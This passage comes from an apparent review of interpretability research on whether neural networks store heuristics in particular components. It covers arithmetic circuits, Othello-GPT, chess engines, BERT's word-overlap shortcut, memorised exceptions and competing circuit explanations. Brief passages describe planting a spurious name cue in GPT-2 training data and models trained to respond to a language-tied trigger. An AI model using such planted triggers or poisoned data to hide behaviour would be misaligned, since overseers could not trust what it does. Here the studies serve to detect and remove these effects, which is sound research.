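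The steering experiment by Du and colleagues offers some independent support for circles. Changing a final 0 into a 1 worked in 98.6% of attempts, and into a 9 in 93.4%, but into a 5 in only 37.4%. Averaged over all starting digits, changing the digit to 9 or 5 worked about equally often (70.4% and 71.9%). Separate rules for the ten digits would not explain why 5 is so much harder to reach from 0. The difference fits a circle, where 1 and 9 are next to 0 and 5 is directly opposite.

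The evidence for the unified account comes from one model and one operation, addition. Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods, because accuracy fell mainly on large numbers when only the 28 neurons remained. They also had to amplify the circular features tenfold to steer the model's answers, so other parts of the network probably matter too.

### Which claim of localisation the results support

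The weak claim, that some components matter more than others, is well established, and much of the strong claim also holds for whole sets of neurons. Necessity, the share of performance lost when a set is removed, is over 0.99 for the 320 neurons that Du and colleagues studied and about 0.75 for the 28 that Feucht and colleagues studied. Small sets are also nearly sufficient if attention heads and earlier layers keep working. Kisako and colleagues compared circuits rather than neurons, and their results suggest that arithmetic is fairly separate from grammar.

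The case is weaker for single rules. The average type of heuristic has a necessity of about 0.31 (29 points out of 95) on the calculations it covers. We should expect a low figure if the rules add up and overlap, so it doesn't show that the rules are unreal. But it does show that a rule's neurons aren't always indispensable where the rule applies. The experiments support the claim that identifiable neurons push the answer in a predictable direction, and that the model's accuracy comes from many such pushes together.

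The experiments also don't settle what the rules are. A neuron that is active for even results could be a parity heuristic, part of the units circuit or half of a circle of period 2, and removing it would have much the same effect in each case. Researchers can therefore be more confident about which neurons are involved than about which rules they implement. Almost all of this evidence comes from models of modest size, mostly from the Llama 3 family, doing short calculations in a single step.

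## What did researchers find when they took apart a model that plays Othello?

Researchers can check which rules neurons follow more easily in the board game Othello than in arithmetic, because Othello has few rules to compare with what they find in the network. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. A legal move puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

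Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million weights. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "D3, E3". The training data didn't include the rules or any description of the board. Since the moves are random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Othello-GPT comes close to this, and its top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions.

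### Reading the board from the network

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read from the running state whether each square was black, white or empty. These were about 75% accurate, while non-linear probes reached 98.7%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Their linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate.

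A probe of this kind gives a direction in the running state for each possible content of each square. Nanda and colleagues used these directions to edit the board inside the network, for example by adding the "mine" direction for a square that held an opponent's disc. They compared the model's predictions with the moves legal on the edited board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.1 with it, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. The model therefore uses this internal board to choose moves.

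Othello-GPT can easily work out which squares are empty, because a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if an earlier move named it. Attention heads in the first layer copy this information forward from the earlier moves. Colour is harder to track, since a disc can change colour many times. A person would update the board after every move, which can take 60 successive steps, but Othello-GPT has only 8 layers. It also cannot start from the finished board of the previous move, because the early layers cannot use a board that is ready only in the later layers. It therefore has to work out all the colours in a few steps, largely in parallel.

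### Neurons that recognise board patterns

In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager argued that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board with a bag of heuristics. One of their examples is neuron 421 in layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7). If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the network's estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a move at A4 may well have captured those discs. But the rule doesn't take into account whose discs they were, so it sometimes pushes the wrong way. Later layers correct the mistake, but the network takes longer to settle on the right colours. They also found squares whose estimated colour rose and fell from layer to layer, as we would expect if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

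The study's main figures concern the next stage, in which the network turns the board into legal moves. A move is legal if at least one pattern is present, such as "G1 is empty, F1 is yours and E1 is mine". The shape of the board allows 1,036 such patterns. Along a row from left to right, a move on the first square can trap one to six discs, a move on the second can trap one to five, and so on, for a total of 21 patterns. Eight rows and eight columns, each in both directions, give 672 patterns, and the diagonals add 364.

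The researchers treated each MLP neuron as a detector that is "on" when its activation exceeds a threshold. They scored each neuron by F1, which reaches 1 only if the neuron is on whenever one of its patterns is present and never otherwise. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Each detects a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. When the researchers lowered the F1 cutoff to 0.9 and included neurons that detect patterns for more than one move, coverage rose to 90.6%.

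Ablating the neurons had a much less striking effect. In layers 3 to 6, switching off a pattern neuron on average lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% and changed that of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, perhaps because other neurons detect the same pattern. In layer 7, the last, ablation instead raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally make legal moves less likely. The researchers suspected that the last layer evens out the probabilities, since training rewards giving all legal moves an equal chance. Knowing which pattern a neuron detects is therefore not enough to tell whether it makes the move more or less likely.

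Some neurons respond to the number of moves played and hardly depend on the board position. This is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, while late in the game most empty squares are legal.

### Replacing neurons with written rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2024 study, describes an automatic search for the rules. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

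They then replaced these well-explained neurons, layer by layer, with the trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they set the same neurons to their averages instead, accuracy fell sharply. This is better evidence than ablation alone because it shows that the trees' rules can replace the neurons, at least roughly.

Singh and colleagues ran a finer test of whether the rules are specific. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees match one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other, the control, was present. With the squares nearest the centre excluded, the move's logit fell by 1.85 for the targeted pattern and by 0.68 for the control. Its probability fell below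 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, against 0.76% for the control. The tenfold difference is impressive, but the move still kept more than 1% of its probability in over nine cases out of ten. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

Some of what they missed may be due to the small size of the trees. A pattern that traps three discs has five conditions (one empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own), and a tree with four questions cannot check them all. The researchers also accept that some computations may be spread over groups of neurons, which fitting one tree per neuron would not find.

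Disc flipping may not depend on such rules alone. Singh and colleagues report that in 2025 Jim Maar found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following such rules. They say their decision trees therefore do not cover these circuits.

### An exact method can look like a bag of rules

One reply to the 2024 study questioned whether finding local rules tells us anything about the absence of an algorithm. It pointed to a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps, however long the numbers are. Column addition works from right to left, because each column has to wait for the carry from the one before. The parallel circuit instead works out every carry directly from the digits. If a and b are the digits of the two numbers and the columns are numbered from the right, the rule is

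carry into column i = 1 if, for some column j < i, a_j = b_j = 1, and every column between j and i contains at least one 1

In 011 + 001, which is 3 + 1, column 0 has two 1s and column 1 has one, so a 1 carries into column 2 and the answer is 100, or 4. For numbers with eight binary digits, the circuit makes 36 such checks, one for each pair of columns i and j. A researcher who examined it gate by gate would find gates that respond to conditions such as "both digits in column 2 are 1, and column 3 contains a 1". No single gate looks like addition and the gates seem unrelated, but the circuit always gives the right answer.

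The rule for legal moves in Othello has the same form:

square s is legal if s is empty and, in some direction and for some n ≥ 1, the next n squares are "yours" and the one after is "mine"

Any network that applied this rule in parallel would contain detectors for particular lines of discs on particular squares. We would therefore expect to find the 610 pattern neurons in an exact algorithm as well as in a bag of heuristics. A pattern is not a heuristic in the sense used so far, because a move that completes one is always legal.

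The objection is weaker against the rest of the evidence. Neuron 421 gives wrong answers that other parts of the model have to correct, which never happens in the adder. The neurons that track the number of moves respond to what is likely rather than what is legal. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the thirtieth move, the model often identifies all the legal moves in a layer before the one where its internal board is fully correct. They suggest that it uses simpler cues when few squares are empty, though editing the internal board still changes its predictions at that stage. The evidence for heuristics is therefore stronger for board tracking and the endgame than for the pattern neurons that produced the most impressive numbers.

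### What would decide the matter

Circuit theory provides a test for when many local checks amount to an algorithm. Each circuit has a fixed size, so adding longer numbers requires a larger one, and in principle the circuits for different lengths could have nothing in common. They count as a single method if a short program can write out the circuit for any length. The equivalent for Othello-GPT would be a short description that generates all of its rules. The 1,036 patterns have such a description, as the formula above shows, but it isn't known whether the rules the network actually learned have one too, particularly those for flipping.

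A convincing test would generate rules for every square from one template, replace the neurons with them, and check that the network still makes the same predictions, including its mistakes. Singh and colleagues took a step towards this with their trees, but they fitted each tree separately, so the result is still a long list.

Some evidence suggests that the internal board has a shorter description. Linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe from one vector per square, one vector per colour and a shared way of combining them. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. A standard method of compressing the 192 directions to about the same size reached only 85%, so separating square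 from colour is what saves parameters. Roughly 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were also neighbours on the board, although the probe's training did not require this. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes this way, and they did not study its rules.

In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained individual networks on both ordinary Othello and an invented variant, such as one that flips only the outermost trapped discs or one that deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Each network used largely the same directions to represent both games' boards. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as probes trained on that other game. A mechanism in the middle layers selected which rules to apply, and the researchers could steer it to switch games. So the network does not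 keep a separate bag of rules for each game, but these results do not show how it applies either set.

Othello-GPT's errors are also evidence of how it works, since an exact algorithm would make none. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% near the end. They also cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. That version can accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games if someone replaces even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games does not have this weakness, so how closely a network matches the real rules seems to depend heavily on its training data.

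### Algorithms and heuristics in chess models

A network can also contain both an algorithm and heuristics. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. It represents the move it would make on its following turn and uses this to choose its current move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied a version of the logit lens to every layer and found 8,648 puzzles that the network solved at some intermediate layer but got wrong in its final answer. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

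Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which would be sensible in most positions. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the original 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Someone who had found only the look-ahead circuit would have mispredicted the network's move in all 8,648 original puzzles. The researchers traced much of the override to the final feed-forward layer, but did not identify the neurons or rules responsible. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the engine's attention and MLP layers into sparser parts and found recognisable tactical considerations running in parallel.

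Another chess model, Maia-3, imitates human players of a chosen skill level. One of its attention heads is an example of how easily researchers can mislabel a component. Litman, in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026), studied knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. When head 5 in layer 5 was switched off, the model stopped playing the fork in 62 of 100 positions. The fork's logit fell by 2.94, while switching off any other head in that layer changed it by at most 0.14. These results suggested that the head detects forks.

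But in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), Litman found that switching off the head made almost no difference to pawn forks (+0.10). For ordinary knight moves, switching it off raised the logits of pointless moves by 0.78 and lowered those of good attacking moves by 0.67. Litman now describes the head as an "auditor" of knight moves that supports useful ones and suppresses aimless ones. The original ablation correctly showed that the head mattered for knight forks, but it tested only positions involving a knight.

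The location of a computation can also change while the weights stay the same. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each attention head in a larger version of Maia-3 at skill ratings from 700 to 2500. Litman then averaged the heads' depths, weighting each head by its effect on a move. For knight forks, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, but two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential and accounted for 30% of the total effect at the highest rating. Researchers who had mapped the circuit only at beginner level would have underestimated these heads' effect on expert moves.

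## Do shortcuts in language understanding sit in particular attention heads?

English has no short rulebook like Othello's, so researchers looking for heuristics in language usually start from one shortcut they can state exactly. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise.

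### A test for judging by shared words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to catch models that use this shortcut. One example pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", whose words all appear in the premise but which doesn't follow from it. HANS contains 30,000 pairs, and the shortcut gives the right answer on exactly half.

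The researchers tested four models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. One was BERT, a Google transformer that was among the best models at the time. All four were nearly always right when the correct answer was "entailment". When it wasn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

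Training on MNLI did little to steer the models away from the shortcut, since 2,158 pairs support it and only 261 contradict it. Of the contradicting pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about the word "not". People find HANS hard too. Asami and Sugawara cite a human accuracy of 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI.

### Nine heads that every smaller network kept

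BERT's score on HANS improves if fine-tuning (extra training on a particular task) continues long after its MNLI score has levelled off. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied a BERT model trained this long. It scored 83.3% on MNLI and 86.7% on subject-object swaps, but only 33.0% on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

The researchers looked for smaller networks inside the model by pruning it. They kept the model's weights fixed and gave each attention head and MLP layer a switch that could take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to keep the pruned network's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushed a chosen share of them towards 0. The researchers then rounded every switch to on or off, and replaced the output of each part that was off with that part's average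 output.

They ran the search 12 times from different random starting points. With half the parts removed, all 12 networks stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely. One got 41.4% on swaps and 18.0% on "if" sentences, while another got 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% of the parts removed, almost every network failed HANS completely, as if it only counted shared words, but kept most of the full model's MNLI accuracy, scoring 74 to 76%.

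Nine attention heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, appeared in all 24 networks. If the searches had picked heads at random, even the 12 smallest networks would almost never have shared a head. Four of the nine attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. Others attend to a neighbouring word or to the marker that separates the sentences.

This is fairly loose localisation. The searches never removed an MLP layer, and even the smallest networks still had dozens of heads, so the nine heads common to all the networks are not sufficient by themselves. Attention patterns also show only where a head gets its information, not how it uses that information.

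### Why the shortcut and the correct rule are not separate circuits

A model that can use both the shortcut and the correct rule might have a circuit for each, with training determining which one it uses. Researchers have used this idea to explain "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly generalises. If the idea is right, the two circuits should have different parts, and the smallest subnetwork that matches the full model should shrink when the model generalises, because a compact general circuit replaces a sprawling one.

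Neither prediction held in BERT. The networks that failed HANS shared their core heads with those that partly passed, and the same nine heads were already present just before the model began to generalise. As the model's HANS scores rose, the smallest subnetwork that could match its HANS performance became much larger, while the size needed for MNLI hardly changed. The model seems to have kept using its early heads and started using more.

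Ablation gives the most direct evidence. If the core heads served only the shortcut, switching them off should improve accuracy on HANS. The table shows the accuracy of the full model, in per cent, after the removal of various heads:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject-object swaps | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 33.5 |
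| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 41.1 |
| Three core heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 |

Removing head 0 in layer 4 halved accuracy on swaps and barely affected MNLI. Removing the three heads in the last row one at a time lowered accuracy on swaps by a total of 75.8 points, and removing them together lowered it by 83.1. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads outside the core build on its output. This makes sense for swaps, because a model can't detect that the doctor and the president have changed roles until it has matched "doctor" with "doctor" and "president" with "president". Matching words is a shortcut only if the model doesn't go on to compare their roles.

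The heads in the core differ, though. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on "if" sentences by 8 points, as we would expect if that head served only a shortcut.

The researchers found a similar core of eight heads in a BERT model trained to recognise paraphrased questions, and five of the eight were the same as before. BERT may therefore have had word-matching heads before fine-tuning. The main results also held for two other models of that generation, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion weights or more may generalise differently.

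### Memorised exceptions

Besides learning rules that are too broad, models memorise answers to individual odd cases. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) tested whether particular layers store these answers. They fine-tuned four small language models, each with 12 layers, on 12 tasks such as judging entailment, sentiment or topic. In each task, they gave 15% of the training examples a random wrong label, which the models could learn only by memorising it.

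To find which layers stored memorised wrong labels, Dankers and Titov trained a second copy of each model on the correct labels and moved some of its layers into the first copy. If the mixed network stops producing the wrong labels but still handles ordinary examples, the swapped layers probably mattered for memorisation. They tested this method on models in which only two known layers could learn the mislabelled task, and it found those layers almost every time. Two other common methods, gradients and probes, ranked a correct layer first only just over 60% of the time.

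In the ordinary models, swapping the most influential single layer usually undid less than 15% as much memorisation as swapping all 12. In the two tasks that the researchers describe in detail, undoing it completely required swapping 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, but the better a model generalised on a task, the more its later layers contributed. These results are good evidence against storage in a single layer, but not against storage in a few neurons in each of many layers. Dankers and Titov analysed the mislabelled examples as a group, so a single example might depend on fewer layers.

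Memorised exceptions can depend on the general rule they contradict. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition problems, 5% of which had wrong answers. The models first learned to give the correct sums even for those 5%, and memorised the wrong answers later. Even after memorisation, in about half of these cases, the logit lens still showed the correct first digit at an intermediate layer, before the final layer replaced it with the memorised one.

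In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". Erasing the mentor's identity from the running state damaged memorised wrong answers as well as correct ones, although a model could have memorised an answer without working out who the mentor was. In these models, the memorised wrong answers depend on the rule that produces correct ones, much as BERT's correct rule depends on its shortcut.

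### Removing a misleading cue

The BERT results imply that deleting the heads behind a shortcut can make a model worse. This is less of a problem when the model doesn't need the cue to judge correctly. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted such a cue in the data they used to train GPT-2 to classify film reviews. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted one actor's name if the review was positive and another's if it was negative. When the name from the negative reviews appeared in positive test reviews, accuracy on them fell from 84.1% to 54.3%.

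Patching traced the effect mainly to three heads in the last two layers. These heads read information that MLP layers, especially the first, had added to the name. Copying this circuit's activations into reviews with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the accuracy change on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Switching off the heads cut the average damage done by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and hardly affected results on reviews with their original names.

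Most heads and neurons are not so easy to label. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession predict the label equally well in these biographies, so the classifier could fit the training data using either one.

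The researchers then used a version of attribution patching to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and looked at which words it promoted. They judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession (some promoted words associated with women, for example) and set those to zero. They call this method SHIFT. The results below, in per cent, come from a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

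| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A classifier that ignored gender would match the gender label about 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the cue. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used the balanced set to choose the most harmful ones. They couldn't choose them by reading texts because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

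*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of this experiment. It scores the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with ideal training − original accuracy)

For profession in the table, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes autoencoders specialised for a narrow subject, which raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. But that experiment used balanced data to help select features, whereas Marks and colleagues deliberately did not.

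SHIFT depends on a person recognising the unwanted cue, which is easy for gender. It also depends on features keeping their meaning in new texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this, because classifiers built on an autoencoder's features often performed worse on altered inputs than ordinary logistic regression.

Deleting a feature also prevents its legitimate use, which would be a serious drawback with word matching. The method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead blocks the model from learning the misleading correlation and leaves the feature in place. *UNMASK* (2026) avoids the network's internals altogether by searching the training data for likely shortcuts and then training the model to rely on them less. On the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, this raised BERT's accuracy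 from 9.5% to 54.3%, with large differences between runs, and it lowered accuracy on MNLI by less than 1 point.

### Shortcuts and biases in newer models

Reliance on word overlap is harder to establish in larger models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without worked examples in the prompt, and much better with one. An 8-billion-weight model they trained themselves stayed at chance on HANS, but it was also at chance on MNLI, where the shortcut would have helped, so its failure looks more like trouble with the task than reliance on shared words. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that overlap may explain some of Qwen2.5-72B's success at drawing inferences from metaphors, though the evidence is a correlation across datasets.

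Strengthening grammar-related attention heads has helped only a little. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), multiplying the output of several such heads in Gemma 3 1B by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%.

The clearest case of a shortcut that has been located in newer models involves negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the shortcut is to name something associated with amphibians, such as a frog. Given two possible answers, the models preferred the correct one on only 45 to 58% of these prompts, compared with 92 to 97% when the prompt had no "not". Yet adding "not" shifted the logits in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so some part of the models was processing the negation.

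The researchers then restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that the last position could no longer collect information from most of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points, but only to between 64 and 69%. These figures are for the best layer in each model, so they probably overstate the method's benefit. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention around layer 14 carries the meaning of the negated phrase (for example, "solid" for "not gas"), while attention around layer 17 promotes the shortcut.

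The heuristic core therefore doesn't apply to this case. Removing BERT's word-matching heads damaged the correct rule, whereas removing late attention in these models helped it, probably because the negation mechanism doesn't depend on the shortcut's output. Zhou and colleagues also located the shortcut mainly by layer, which is less precise than identifying particular heads.

Other recent work does find the kind of reuse seen in BERT. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models of up to 24 billion weights that had been trained to respond to a trigger tied to a particular language, such as French. The heads that responded to the trigger overlapped with those the models normally use for that language. The shared heads made up 18 to 43% of the two groups combined, compared with almost none for shuffled groups.

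Social biases can act as heuristics about people, and the neurons associated with them vary by language and type of bias. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared these neurons in four languages across three models. Any two languages shared 6.6 to 30.6% of them, with the lowest figures for pairs that included Filipino. Different types of bias, such as bias about disability, shared 11.4 to 80.8%. Removing the bias neurons found with German prompts would therefore leave most of those found with Chinese prompts in place.

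## Can a search for circuits find several answers, or a false one?

Most of the searches described so far found one set of neurons, heads or features. That result is weaker evidence than it seems if a second search of the same network would find a different set, or if the same search would also succeed in a network that had learned nothing.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for competing explanations in networks small enough that they could check almost every candidate. They distinguish two ways to search. In a "where-then-what" search, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. In a "what-then-where" search, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for the places in the network that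 hold its intermediate results.

One of their networks computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. For the where-then-what search, the researchers ran every possible circuit by itself and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for logic gates (simple operations such as AND and OR) that fitted each neuron's activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

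For the what-then-where search, they tested two algorithms by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the algorithm is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and a certain neuron holds the first half. Copying that neuron's activation from a run on the inputs 1 and 0 into a run on 0 and 0 should then change the output from 0 to 1. Both algorithms passed every such test, in 159 different ways altogether.

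Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the where-then-what search and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

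Some of these competing explanations are nearly identical. In one "exclusive or" network, two of the listed interpretations differ only in the gate they assign to the final neuron, and those two gates give different outputs only for a combination of values that never occurs in that circuit. The counts therefore overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. But some differences are real. In the same network, either of two neurons can hold the result "at least one input is 1", so the location of that result is ambiguous even when the algorithm is fixed.

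Méloux and colleagues accept that finding several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Having several explanations does matter for the claim that a heuristic is in one neuron and not another.

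*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which a better experiment shows which of several circuits is correct. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, and so is a circuit with only B or with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But if the experimenter forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains.

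This example has a correct localised explanation, but the usual faithfulness score isn't enough to identify it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

### Circuits in GPT-2 that barely overlap

Language models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 on the sentences about John buying flowers for Mary. Their search prunes the model much as Bhaskar and colleagues pruned BERT, but removes single connections instead of whole heads and layers. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

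The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They shared 96, or 4.1% of the 2,351 connections found in at least one of them, which is about what chance would produce. With everything else set to zero, each circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. In 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits averaged about 930 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Even without the penalty, 20 runs had only 20 connections in common.

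Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task, but still regard such circuits as meaningful. Some of their results support localisation more than the tiny overlap suggests. The 11 connections the searches shared were enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them, which form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. Cutting any one of the three in the full model made almost no difference, but cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

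The two large circuits also don't behave like independent copies of the same mechanism. Removing the first from the model leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, roughly chance. The shared connections may be crucial, or the rest of the network may overwhelm the second circuit's output. Either way, a subnetwork that can do the task in isolation may not be what the model relies on in normal use.

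The test was also easy to pass, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this goal with a stricter one, matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The overlap between the two least similar circuits was 6.4% with the original goal and 34% with the stricter one. They suspect that the additional shared connections serve the model's output in general and not this task. Still, we would expect this increase if the circuits differed partly because the original test was too easy.

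Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct defence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They tested whether circuits that look different also do different things. Five Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by answering "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

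The circuits for rare tokens were larger, and circuits from different bands contained different connections. Much of the difference came from the search, since repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits. Connections that the search had found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and a core of connections common to most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The differences between circuits are therefore weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

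A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected a real one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablation had already confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss advantages below roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and they did not check for specialised features inside a component.

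Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. This would preserve a localised explanation of those connections, but not the claim that every connection in a published circuit belongs to the mechanism. A related defence is that the algorithm stays the same even when the components carrying it out change. Hu and colleagues cite studies that found this pattern, with the algorithm fairly stable across training and model size. This defence supports mechanistic explanation, but accepting it means giving up part of the claim about location.

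### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. If researchers test 1,000 locations with a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 will pass even when there is no real effect.

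*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests accounts for the correlations but not for the probe's accuracy. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features when they applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers.

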